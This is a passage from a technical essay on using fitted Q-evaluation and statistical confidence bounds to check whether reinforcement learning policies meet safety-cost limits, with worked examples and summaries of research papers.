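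Suppose the log contains equal numbers of transitions at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 km/h, and the class contains only straight-line functions of speed. A straight line can fit a reward proportional to speed exactly, but it can't fit a cost of 1 for exceeding 50 km/h, because that cost jumps from 0 to 1. The best straight line gives −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 at the five speeds. Suppose also that the policy always holds its current speed, which meets the second requirement. With γ = 0.9 and an endless drive, the true cumulative cost at 60 km/h is 10, but FQE estimates 7. At 50 km/h the true cost is 0, but FQE estimates 4. The reward estimate is exact at both speeds, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

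Divergence mostly comes from the second requirement, and with least squares it affects all signals with the same features and discount. In the one-parameter example where FQE diverged, each pass multiplied the error by 1.08, and it would do so for any reward or cost. If the reward estimate diverges, we should not trust a cost estimate that looks stable, because it may just have started closer to its fixed point. In the extreme case, where the cost never occurs in the log and FQE starts from zero, every target is zero and the estimate stays at zero however many passes we run.

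### Why costs are often harder

Safety costs are often zero almost everywhere. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tests safe learning on robot tasks where one limit allows 5 speed violations in 1,000 steps. Other tasks combine a small reward for progress at every step with costs that rarely occur.

Suppose an action causes a collision one time in a thousand, and the log contains it 500 times. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of those 500 led to a collision, in which case a table gives an immediate cost of zero. If exactly one did, the table gives 0.002, twice the true value. No number of collisions out of 500 gives 0.001, so FQE can't get the right answer from these data. Even if the log contains a million transitions, the other 999,500 don't help if they concern different actions.

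Careful operators make this worse, because they avoid the actions whose risks we need to know. Suppose the hospital's doctors gave the high dose of the clot-dissolving drug to only 50 patients, and the dose leads to 80 recoveries and 5 serious bleeds per 100 patients. Among those 50, we would expect 40 recoveries, give or take 3, and 2.5 bleeds, give or take 1.5. Per 100 patients, that is an uncertainty of about 6 recoveries and 3 bleeds. The uncertainty for bleeds is smaller in absolute terms, but it is as large as the safety board's entire limit of 3 per 100.

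Those 50 patients may not be typical either. Doctors probably chose the high dose for people who seemed robust, perhaps for reasons that nobody recorded. FQE would then underestimate the bleeding among ordinary patients. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the state omits something that affected both the dose and the outcome.

### Ranking rewards and checking limits

To compare policies by return, we only need FQE to rank them correctly, whereas to check a safety constraint, we need the estimated cost to fall on the correct side of the limit. If FQE estimates two policies' returns as 12 and 9 when the true values are 10 and 7, we still choose the better one. If it estimates a policy's collision probability as 0.12 when the true value is 0.09 and the limit is 0.10, we reject a safe policy.

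Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) saw a difference of this kind in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CAPS, learns from a log and is designed for cost limits that may change after training. Its simplest version has two policies, one trained to maximise reward and one to minimise cost. In each state, both propose an action. CAPS discards an action if its predicted future cost plus the cost already incurred in the episode exceeds the limit. It then takes the remaining action with the higher predicted reward, or the action with the lower predicted cost if neither remains.

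CAPS normally takes its predictions from the Q-functions it learns while training the policies. Chemingui and colleagues replaced these with FQE estimates of both reward and cost for each of the two policies. The cost estimates were often above the limit, which made CAPS too cautious. It fell back on the lowest-cost action and earned little reward. When they used FQE only for the rewards and kept the original cost function, performance was comparable to normal CAPS.

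One suggested explanation for the FQE version's excess caution is estimation error, because the reward estimates only had to distinguish between actions, while the cost estimates had to be precise. This is plausible, but the two versions also predict different things. The original cost function predicts the cost of taking an action and then following the *safest* policy. FQE for the reward-maximising policy predicts the cost of taking the action and then continuing to maximise reward. Suppose the limit is 10, and a fast action costs 6 if the car drives carefully afterwards but 25 if it keeps driving fast. Normal CAPS would allow the action, and the FQE version would reject it, even if both predictions were exact. So some of the excess caution may have come from evaluating the reward-maximising policy instead of the safest one.

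The paper is also somewhat inconsistent about what the test showed. It says in one place that methods like FQE aren't reliable enough to ensure safety, and in another that the version with FQE stayed safe but lost reward. The second statement matches the reported behaviour, so the test is evidence that the estimated costs were too high for the purpose, not that they missed dangers.

Normal CAPS also had trouble with tight limits. One of its two variants stayed within the limit on 33 of 38 tasks when the limit was 20, or 40 for the harder robot tasks. With limits of 5 and 10, it did so on only 18. Tight limits leave less room for estimation errors, but they are also harder to meet even with exact cost estimates, so we can't tell how many of the 15 extra failures were due to bad estimates.

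### Weighting the data towards the policy

The occupancy weighting of van der Laan and Kallus removes the need for Bellman completeness when the weights are exact. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) defines the weights so that they depend on the policy, the log, the starting states and the discount, but not on the reward. We can therefore use one set of weights for all rewards and costs with the same discount. We can also multiply the logged rewards or costs by the weights and average them to get a second estimate without a Q-function.

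In the two-state example, starting from A with γ = 0.9, the policy makes 1 discounted visit to A and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to B. The expected return is 1 × 1 + 0.72 × 2 = 2.44, and the expected collision cost is 1 × 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.272. Both use the same visit counts, and both match the FQE estimates. If the visit-count calculation and FQE disagree on a real problem, at least one of them is wrong.

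Reweighting the log doesn't make up for missing data. If the policy often brakes on ice and the log contains only one example of this, that example gets a very large weight, and the collision estimate depends almost entirely on how that one drive ended.

### Choosing among fitted models

FQE can give quite different costs depending on choices such as the size of the network and how long it is trained. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that people use FQE to tune learning algorithms even though FQE itself needs tuning. In a footnote, it also reports that FQE often diverged on policies trained with conservative Q-learning, a popular algorithm for learning from logs, and that another research group had seen the same.

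Choosing the Q-function whose predictions are closest to the one-step targets on held-out transitions can select the wrong function, even with unlimited data. In the two-state example, the true collision costs are 0.272 in A and 0.1 in B. Suppose a second candidate gives 0.344 and 0.2. If half the held-out transitions come from each state, the true function has a mean squared error of 0.111 and the wrong one has 0.104. The wrong function can have the lower error because each function's targets depend on its own predictions. From A, the true function's targets are 0.09 after a safe step and 1 after a collision. The wrong function doubles the predicted cost in B, which raises the first target to 0.18. This brings the two targets closer together, so they are easier to predict.

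Another option is to estimate how far each candidate violates the Bellman equation on average, but this usually needs another regression per candidate, which has its own settings. LSTD-Tournament, a method from Liu and colleagues, avoids this extra regression. For every candidate, it takes the differences between predictions and targets, multiplies them by each candidate's values, and averages the products over the held-out data. The candidate's score is the largest of these averages in absolute value, and the method picks the candidate with the lowest score. For the true function, the differences average zero in every state, so its score is 0 with enough data. The wrong candidate is too high by 0.1 in B and scores 0.01, so the method picks the right one.

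One method for choosing among candidate Q-functions provably works if one of them is the true Q-function, though the guarantee weakens when candidates are very similar. Tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, used candidates of known quality, made by altering the simulator. The reported results are promising.

Van der Laan and colleagues multiply by the *differences* between candidates instead. Their guarantees allow for every candidate being wrong, in which case the method should choose one nearly as good as the best available. The guarantees also don't weaken just because candidates are similar. On Hopper, their unweighted version was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament, and on a second benchmark the two were about equally good. Another version adds occupancy weights, which sometimes helped further in tests where the researchers controlled how well the data covered the policy.

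Both papers aim to estimate a return, and a rare cost may be harder to estimate. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the variant of LSTD-Tournament used in the Hopper experiments can do badly when candidates differ mainly in rare states that the held-out data miss. Two models of collision risk may well give similar estimates on an empty road but different ones in the half-second before a crash. The best model for the reward also need not be the best for collisions, so the evaluator should repeat the selection for each signal.

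An estimated cost can nearly satisfy the Bellman equation and still have a large error. In a task that never ends, an estimate that is too low by 1 everywhere violates the equation by only 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, warn that violations of the equation are a poor proxy for errors in the value, and propose mixing the usual one-step equation with a two-step version to make such errors more visible. When the two are mixed equally, the same error produces a violation of about 0.015. However, the two-step version requires importance weights for two actions, which makes the estimate noisier.

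### Estimates that lean towards caution

Estimation errors can go in either direction, but choosing a policy by its estimated safety cost tends to select one whose cost is underestimated. Suppose ten policies all have a collision probability of 0.12, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest of the ten will be about 0.09 on average. A company with a limit of 0.10 would probably find at least one policy that appears to meet it, although none does.

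Training a policy has a similar effect. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) explains that, with rewards, the estimated values of some actions are far too high where the log has no data. The policy moves towards those actions, their inflated values enter the next targets, and the error spreads to actions that the log covers well. FQE breaks this cycle by holding the policy fixed. But if the policy learned from the same log, it may already prefer actions that look better in that log than they are. An action looks better when its cost is underestimated, and Li and colleagues note that underestimated costs often lead to unsafe policies.

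Researchers often respond by deliberately biasing the estimates, upwards for costs and downwards for rewards. Li and colleagues have several networks predict a range of possible totals, then drop the lowest predictions for cost and the highest for reward before averaging. If the predicted costs are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.2, and dropping one of the zeros raises it to 0.25.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies the bias to states and actions that look dangerous or unfamiliar. It scores each logged state and action by the largest discounted cost that follows within a fixed number of steps, so an action that leads to a crash five steps later gets a bad score. A generative model then produces variations on the logged states and actions, and a classifier picks out the ones to bias. Training raises the cost estimates and lowers the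 reward estimates for those. The paper reports competitive results on a standard set of safe-learning tasks, with the clearest gains in safety.

Both methods are for training policies, and their results don't show how accurate a pessimistic FQE estimate would be. Pessimism also introduces a possible sign error that plain FQE doesn't have. Software written for rewards lowers the values of unfamiliar actions to make them look worse. If we give it collisions as if they were rewards, it lowers the estimated number of collisions and makes unfamiliar actions look safe.

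Too much pessimism makes an evaluation useless. If the hospital added 2 bleeds per 100 to every estimate, it would reject even its current rule, which has 2 bleeds per 100 by direct count. The right margin depends on how uncertain the estimate is, so the hospital needs confidence bounds to set it. It seems best to report the ordinary estimate next to the cautious one, so that the safety board can see how much was deliberately added.

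### Agents that act in text

Coverage is especially difficult for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing commands or clicking on web pages. A racing car with 12 possible actions will repeat each of them many times, whereas an agent can phrase the same search in thousands of ways. The agent's next step may also depend on everything before it. Two logged episodes may therefore share no states, and FQE can combine their transitions only if the network learns which histories are equivalent for the task.

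Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested FQE on LLM agents as a baseline for their own method. The four environments were question answering with searches, text-based science experiments, text-based household chores, and online shopping. None of the logs came from the model under evaluation. To get policies of varying quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the agent's actions with random ones. They then ran every policy in its environment and compared the policies' true ranking with the estimated ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

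FQE averaged 0.10 over six comparisons. It scored 0.82 in one of the two comparisons on household chores, but between −0.21 and 0.12 in the other five. Importance sampling did worse, averaging −0.61, because its weights varied by about 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

Their own method, ADWM, averaged 0.82 and was positive in all six. It learns a simulator from the log. When the agent acts, the simulator generates the next observation in a compressed numerical form. They trained this compression on the tasks themselves because ordinary text representations can place two sentences close together when they differ only by a "not". For safety, that could mean confusing a command that deletes a folder with one that doesn't.

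Five of the six comparisons used only five policies each, so the individual correlations are very uncertain. For the household comparison where FQE did well, the 95 per cent interval for ADWM runs from −0.91 to 1. Replacing actions with random ones is also an artificial way to make an agent worse. A new model that is better at its task but slightly more careless would be a more realistic test, and probably a harder one.

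All four environments measured task success, and none included a separate safety cost. Liu and colleagues point out that a rank correlation doesn't test whether the estimates are the right size. An evaluator could rank five agents correctly while estimating only half the true number of deleted files for each. An agent that deletes 8 files per 1,000 tasks would then get an estimate of 4 and pass a limit of 5.

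## How much evidence is needed to declare a constraint satisfied?

An estimated cost can fall on the wrong side of a limit by chance, even if FQE has no systematic error. Suppose FQE estimates a driving policy's collision probability at 0.08 and the limit is 0.10. The *standard error*, which measures how much the estimate would vary across logs of the same size, is 0.02. If the true probability were 0.11, about three logs in ten would still give an estimate below 0.10, and a company that looked only at the estimate would approve a policy that exceeds the limit.

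A safer rule is to assume that the policy breaks the limit, and to approve it only if the data make that implausible. For each cost we compute an upper confidence bound,

Uᵢ = estimate of Jᵢ(π) + z × standard error,

and we approve the policy only if Uᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every i. The multiplier z sets the confidence level. At z = 1.645, the bound is at or above the true cost for 95 per cent of logs. We need only an upper bound because overestimating a cost can't lead anyone to approve an unsafe policy.

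The policy's bound is 0.08 + 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.113, so it fails. To pass with the same estimate, it needs a standard error of 0.0122. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, so this takes about 2.7 (1.645²) times as many episodes.

Even then, if the true probability is 0.08, the new estimate will be above 0.08 about half the time, and the policy will fail again. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the company needs about 6.2 times the original data. The table shows how often the company would approve policies with different true collision probabilities.

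| True probability | Estimate within limit | 95% bound within limit | 95% bound, 6.2 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 98% | 64% | over 99% |
| 0.08 | 84% | 26% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.12 | 16% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

### Five limits at once

With five costs, each 95 per cent bound has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 25 per cent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed error by the number of bounds. Each bound is then allowed a 1 per cent chance of error, z rises to 2.326, and the collision bound becomes 0.127. Passing with an estimate of 0.08 now requires about 5.4 (2.326²) times as much data.

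The company doesn't need this correction if it tests one policy, chosen in advance, and approves it only when all five bounds are within their limits. An unsafe policy breaks at least one limit and would pass the test for that limit at most 5 per cent of the time, so the chance of approving it is also at most 5 per cent. The company does need the correction if it wants all five published bounds to hold at the same time, or if the board might revise a limit after seeing them.

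### What the bound leaves out

These calculations assume that the estimates are roughly normally distributed, that the standard error is accurate, that the episodes are independent, and that nobody chose the policy using the same data. The normal approximation is poor for events that occur only a few times in the log.

These intervals also assume that the estimate is right on average, which they can't be used to check. If the function class can't represent a cost, FQE makes much the same error on every log, so the variation between logs doesn't reveal it.

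When FQE is biased, more data can make a false approval more likely. Suppose a policy's true collision probability is 0.12 and FQE underestimates it by 0.04 on average. With a standard error of 0.02, the company approves this policy 26 per cent of the time. With ten times the data, the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value, and the company approves it about 94 per cent of the time. It therefore helps to report how large a bias would overturn an approval. For an estimate of 0.08 and ten times the data, the upper bound is 0.090, so a bias of about 0.01 would overturn the approval.

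### Bootstrapped FQE

FQE doesn't supply a standard error, because its estimate comes out of a chain of regressions and isn't a simple average over episodes. The *bootstrap* gets around this by resampling the log we have, as a substitute for collecting new ones. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* applies it to a log of K episodes. For an upper bound, the procedure is:

1. Run FQE on the full log.
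2. Draw K episodes from the log at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run FQE on the resampled log and subtract the original estimate from the new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
5. Find the value that only 5 per cent of these differences fall below, and subtract it from the original estimate.

Suppose the original estimate is 0.08 and 5 per cent of the resamples give less than 0.05. The difference is −0.03, and subtracting it from the original estimate gives an upper bound of 0.11. We subtract because a resample's estimate can fall 0.03 below the estimate from the full log, which suggests that the full-log estimate could itself be 0.03 below the true value.

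Step 2 draws whole episodes because transitions from the same episode depend on one another. With hospital data, this means resampling patients rather than single hours of treatment. In Cliff Walking, a small grid world, resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of FQE's errors, while resampling single transitions gave a very irregular, incorrect distribution.

The proofs cover linear functions of fixed features. If this class of functions is Bellman complete and the log is varied enough to determine every coefficient, FQE's error becomes normally distributed as the log grows, and the bootstrap converges to the same distribution. No unbiased estimator has a smaller variance under these conditions.

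In the grid-world tests, the 90 per cent intervals came close to containing the true value 90 per cent of the time as the number of episodes grew. With only 10 episodes they were too narrow, and the paper recommends more than 50. That advice comes from tests on ordinary rewards, and bounding a rare cost takes far more episodes. If the log contains no collisions, no resample contains any either, and the upper bound is zero. The method also worked with a neural network on simulated sepsis patients, although the proofs don't extend to networks.

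Four policies, six signals and 100 resamples take 2,400 runs of FQE. To reduce the computation, one can draw each resample from a new random subset of the log, such as 100 episodes out of 10,000, so that each run processes few distinct episodes. One then compares the result with the FQE estimate for the same subset.

### Joint bounds for related costs

Errors in the estimates of different costs are often correlated. If the log contains unusually few icy roads, FQE may underestimate collisions, hard braking and lateness together. The bootstrap can measure this correlation if we run FQE for every cost on the same resamples. We then find the smallest multiplier at which all the bounds hold simultaneously in 95 per cent of resamples.

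For five costs with independent errors, the multiplier is about 2.32, almost the same as Bonferroni's. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the multiplier falls to about 1.97 and the collision bound from 0.127 to 0.119. Bonferroni remains valid with correlated errors but requires more data than necessary.

*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* proves that the FQE estimates for several policies under one reward are jointly normal in large samples. With least squares on fixed features, we can extend this to several costs of one policy. Any weighted sum of the cost estimates is then the FQE estimate for the same weighted sum of the costs. Every such sum is therefore approximately normal, which implies that the cost estimates are jointly approximately normal.

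### Picking the best of many candidates

The lowest of many estimated costs is probably an underestimate, so its confidence bound is probably too low as well. A candidate with a collision probability just above 0.10 passes the 95 per cent test about once in twenty attempts. If the company tests ten such candidates and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. With 100 candidates, it is over 99 per cent.

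A Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier to 2.58 for ten candidates and 3.29 for 100. With 100 candidates and a standard error of 0.02, a policy passes only if its estimate is below about 0.034.

The company can instead choose a candidate on half of the episodes and test it on the other half. Halving the test data makes the standard error 1.41 times as large, which raises the bound for an estimate of 0.08 from 0.113 to 0.127, the same bound as with a Bonferroni correction for five tests. With one limit, splitting the data therefore gives a tighter bound than Bonferroni if there are more than five candidates. However, it leaves only half of the data for finding a good policy.

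Teams also make selections they don't count. They may retune FQE until the results look sensible, or drop candidates that seem odd. A correction would have to cover everything they tried, which they seldom know. Setting aside some episodes for the final test avoids this problem, provided no one uses them earlier.

### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made such a test part of the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series, if it satisfies

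Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy or other solution that the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with any value above 0 being unacceptable. For the collision limit, g would be the collision probability minus 0.10. Each constraint can have its own g and δ. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web introduction to the subject, explains that the guarantee isn't absolute because an algorithm that needed certainty could never act.

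The algorithm uses one part of the data to search for a candidate that should perform well and pass a safety test. It runs the test on the rest of the data and returns the candidate only if every bound is acceptable. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The safety test can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded outcome, or Student's t-test, which needs less data but assumes normality. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption such as normality. If a company ran a policy directly and saw collisions on 8 per cent of trips, the normal approximation would need about 500 trips to bring the 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate down to 10 per cent, while Hoeffding's inequality would need about 3,700.

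In one experiment, algorithms predicted university grades from the entrance exams of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, with a total gap of almost 0.3 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm kept the gap within a limit of 0.05, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. Penalising the gap with a weight of 0.1 left it at 0.26, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04. Thomas and colleagues point out that the right weight is hard to know before seeing the data.

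Another experiment concerned insulin doses before meals for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A new dosing policy was not allowed to make low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial policy. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this rule, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm did not break the rule in any trial, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

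The standard algorithm used importance sampling and closely resembles the Seldonian one without the constraint, so the comparison did not involve FQE. Importance sampling suits a safety test because each episode gives its own unbiased estimate, and a designer can apply a t-test or Hoeffding's inequality to these estimates. FQE produces a single estimate from all the episodes, which may be biased. A designer could still use bootstrapped FQE in the safety test, but the algorithm would then be quasi-Seldonian at best, because its guarantee would depend on coverage, completeness and a large enough log.

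### No loss on any objective

When nobody has set a limit, the current policy, if there is one, can serve as the baseline. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires a new policy to be, with high probability, at least as good as the current one on every objective, up to a small tolerance. Among the policies that qualify, it chooses the one with the highest weighted sum of the objectives. A badly chosen weight can mean missing a possible improvement, but it should not make any objective noticeably worse.

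The tolerance matters for any test of this kind. If a new dosing rule causes exactly as much bleeding as the old one, a 95 per cent upper bound on the difference falls below zero only 5 per cent of the time.

Satija and colleagues compare two methods:

- **S-OPT** estimates transition probabilities and rewards from counts. It lets the policy depart from the current one mainly where the log has plenty of data, and only if the estimates show no loss on any objective in any state.
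- **H-OPT** uses importance sampling, tests the policy on held-out data, and divides δ by the number of objectives, which is a Bonferroni correction.

Neither uses FQE, although FQE with a table would give the same values as S-OPT's model.

The first tests used 100 random grid worlds in which an agent had to reach the opposite corner quickly and avoid pits. A new policy failed if it was slower or entered more pits than the policy that produced the log. Maximising the weighted sum alone often produced failing policies, however large the log. Adding a requirement that the estimates show no loss worked with large logs but often failed with small ones, because their estimates were unreliable. S-OPT and H-OPT kept failures below the allowed 10 per cent with logs of 10 to 2,000 episodes. After tuning, S-OPT improved more than H-OPT on the same data. On small logs, both did better than the method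 of Le and colleagues, whose guarantee requires good coverage.

S-OPT performs better in experiments than its formal guarantee suggests. The guarantee allows a loss of up to ε/(1 − γ) times the largest possible value, where ε limits how far the policy can depart from the current one. In the grid worlds γ was 0.99, so even ε = 0.01 allows a loss as large as the largest possible value. The case for S-OPT therefore depends mostly on its experimental results.

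Satija and colleagues also used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Survival earned 100 points and death cost 100. A second signal charged 10 points for each treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in similar states. These are the estimates when all the weight is on survival:

| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.78 | 13.58 |
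| Weighted sum only | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| S-OPT | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| H-OPT | 65.95 | 13.37 |

The figures are doubly robust estimates on held-out patients, so we don't know how these policies would do in a hospital. A score of 97.68 would mean that almost every patient survived, which I find hard to believe of a policy that relies so heavily on rare treatments. S-OPT's gain of about one point seems more plausible.

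In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those 722 states, while S-OPT with equal weights on both signals recommended them in 93.

Both methods require the current policy's action probabilities, and S-OPT also requires a finite number of states. If the current policy already exceeds a safety board's limit, a new policy can be no worse and still exceed it. Satija and colleagues note that S-OPT could also handle fixed limits, returning no solution when it can't guarantee that they are met.

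### Learning and testing on the same data

Splitting the data leaves less for each step, while correcting for thousands of candidates makes every bound very wide. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both problems. Their method, safe noisy policy learning, relies on stability. If no single observation strongly affects which policies the algorithm selects, the selection can't overfit much to noise in the data.

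SNPL achieves this by adding noise, a technique from *differential privacy*, which protects individuals in published statistics. For each candidate, it finds the constraint that comes closest to failing, adds random noise to that constraint's bound, and keeps the candidate if the result exceeds a noisy threshold. It stops when it has kept a set number of candidates, ten in the experiments. It then computes bounds without noise for the kept candidates and returns the passing one with the best main outcome. If none passes, it returns the baseline policy.

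The final bounds must be slightly stricter because the data still have some influence on the selection. With the settings in the experiments, the allowed error falls from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. But the bounds have to cover only ten policies, instead of the 2,949 in the main experiment. With two constraints and a Bonferroni correction, this would reduce the multiplier from about 4.1 to about 2.65.

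That experiment used a randomised trial at a consumer technology company that wanted to decide which users should get text messages. A new policy had to keep at least as many users as the baseline without increasing message costs by more than half. With 12,000 observations and bounds that hold at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99 per cent of simulations, and none of these policies broke a constraint. Methods that split the data or corrected for all the candidate policies returned a new policy in at most 34 per cent of simulations.

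SNPL did much worse in a synthetic test where the differences between policies were easier to detect. With 2,500 candidates, it returned a new policy in 20 per cent of runs, against 54 per cent for Bonferroni. With 500 candidates, the figures were 19 and 63 per cent.

SNPL covers single decisions, such as whether to send a message. It estimates their results with importance weights, in one version combined with a regression, and doesn't use FQE. Extending it to FQE would require limiting how much one episode can change the estimate. With poor coverage that change could be large, and the method would have to add so much noise that the selection would be close to random.

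### False approvals and false rejections

A test with a 5 per cent error rate can still approve more unsafe policies than safe ones. Suppose a company tests 100 policies separately, each with a standard error of 0.02. Ninety have a collision probability just over the limit of 0.10, and ten have one of 0.08. On average, the company approves 4.5 of the unsafe policies and 2.6 of the safe ones. With 6.2 times as much data, it would approve 8 of the safe policies but still 4.5 of the unsafe ones.

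Haroon and Fleming (2026) note in *Certified Safety Curation* that their guarantee limits the chance that the method both gives a certificate and is wrong, so where certificates are rare, a larger share of them can be wrong. When Cho and colleagues used three quarters of a small dataset to choose a policy and the rest to test it, up to 44 per cent of the new policies broke a constraint, although the target was 10 per cent. They attribute this to using large-sample bounds on 500 observations or fewer, but the rarity of approvals may also have contributed.

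A failed test doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe. Haroon and Fleming's method, which doesn't use FQE, selects logged episodes for training and uses 200 labelled episodes to try to certify that at most a quarter of the selection is unsafe. It certified the selection on 4 of 15 simulated tasks. Policies trained on the uncertified selections still kept their average cost within the limit on 8 of the other 11 tasks.

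The confidence level should depend on the consequences of accepting an unsafe policy and of rejecting a good one. At 80 per cent confidence, the policy with an estimate of 0.08 has a bound of 0.097 and passes. That might justify a short trial with a safety driver, but probably not selling a million cars. Rejecting a good policy also does harm if the current one is worse, as when a hospital keeps patients on a less effective treatment. Evaluators should choose the level before seeing the results, because any estimate below the limit passes at some level above 50 per cent.

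### When no candidate passes

The UMass introduction gives two reasons why a Seldonian algorithm may find no solution. The user may have asked for something impossible, such as several definitions of fairness that can't all hold at once, or for more certainty than the data allow. A lower confidence bound helps distinguish the two. For the estimate of 0.08, the 95 per cent lower bound is 0.047, so the policy could be on either side of the limit, and more data might settle which. For an estimate of 0.15, the lower bound is 0.117, which is above the limit, so the company should look for a different policy.

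New data help only if they include actions the candidate policy would take. A hospital that never gives the high dose learns nothing about that dose's risks from another year of records, but it could learn something from a small, closely supervised trial. The company could also try a more cautious policy, since any estimate below 0.067 passes if the standard error stays the same.

Every extra test adds to the chance of a false approval. If the company tests a policy once, then again after collecting more data, with a 5 per cent chance of false approval each time, the total chance can reach 10 per cent. Allowing 2.5 per cent for each test keeps the total at or below 5 per cent.

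In the meantime, most organisations will keep the current policy. They can count its harm directly, and if the count is also over the limit, they have to justify keeping the policy.

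## What if the limit concerns rare or worst outcomes rather than an average?

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still occasionally cause severe damage. Suppose a warehouse is comparing two policies for its robots. The steady policy causes $1,000 of damage in every episode. The erratic policy causes none in 99 episodes out of 100 and $100,000 in the remaining one. Both have an expected cumulative cost of $1,000 per episode, so even a perfect FQE estimate would be the same for both.

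| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| Violation probability with a budget of 5 | 0 | 1% |
| CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |

The *violation probability* is the chance that an episode's total cost exceeds its budget. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. Among the erratic policy's worst 5 per cent, one episode in five costs 100 and the others cost nothing, so its CVaR is 20. If the rare accident cost 1,000, CVaR would rise to 200, but the violation probability would stay at 1 per cent. An insurer would probably care more about CVaR, and a regulator who counts incidents would probably care more about the violation probability.

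A common shortcut for CVaR goes wrong here. It averages all costs at or above the 95 per cent quantile, which *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) notes is valid only if no probability mass sits exactly at that quantile. The erratic policy's 95 per cent quantile is 0, and every episode costs at least 0, so the shortcut averages all the episodes and gives 1. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids the problem. With C as the total cost of an episode,

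CVaR = the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / 0.05.

For the erratic policy the smallest value is at t = 0, where the formula gives 1/0.05 = 20.

### Adding the running cost to the state

FQE can estimate the probability that an episode exceeds its cost budget by using running totals, as it does for expected utility. We add the cost so far to the state and replace the recorded costs with zeros, except for a cost of 1 at the last step if the episode's original total exceeded the budget. With γ = 1, the expected total of the new costs is the violation probability.

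Suppose a robot passes through three corridors per episode, and in each it has a 10 per cent chance of a bump that costs 2. The budget is 3, so two bumps exceed it. If the state includes the number of the corridor, FQE gives these probabilities of going over budget:

| Running cost | Before corridor 1 | Before corridor 2 | Before corridor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | – | 0.19 | 0.1 |
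| 4 | – | – | 1 |

The estimates build up from right to left. If a robot has had one bump before corridor 2, its probability of going over budget is 0.19, the sum of the probability that it bumps there (0.1) and the probability that it gets through but bumps in corridor 3 (0.9 × 0.1). Before corridor 1, the probability is 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028. The mean cost is 0.6, a fifth of the budget, and does not measure how often the robot exceeds the budget.

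Adding the running cost to the state leaves less data for each state. If the log holds 1,000 episodes with the same bump rate, only about 180 of them reach corridor 3 with a running cost of 2. But if a bump depends only on the corridor and the robot's action, we can copy every transition and attach a different running cost to each copy. We can then use all 1,000 passages through corridor 3 to estimate every row of the table. Copying gives wrong estimates if the running cost carries information that the rest of the state lacks, for instance if an earlier bump knocked the camera out of line.

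Storing the remaining budget is often more convenient than storing the running cost. If the policy doesn't depend on the budget, one run of FQE then covers many limits. For example, the estimate for a starting budget of 3 is the chance of exceeding 3, and the estimate for a starting budget of 10 is the chance of exceeding 10. We can also use the running cost to estimate CVaR. We set the cost at the end of the episode to max(C − t, 0), where C is the total cost, and make this the only cost. We repeat this for several thresholds t and take the smallest value of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

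For some policies, FQE needs the running cost in the state even to estimate an average. CAPS, the switching method, rejects an action if its predicted cost plus the cost so far exceeds the limit, so it may act differently in the same place depending on how much cost has already built up. Without the running cost, FQE can't work out which action CAPS would take next.

### Fitting the whole distribution

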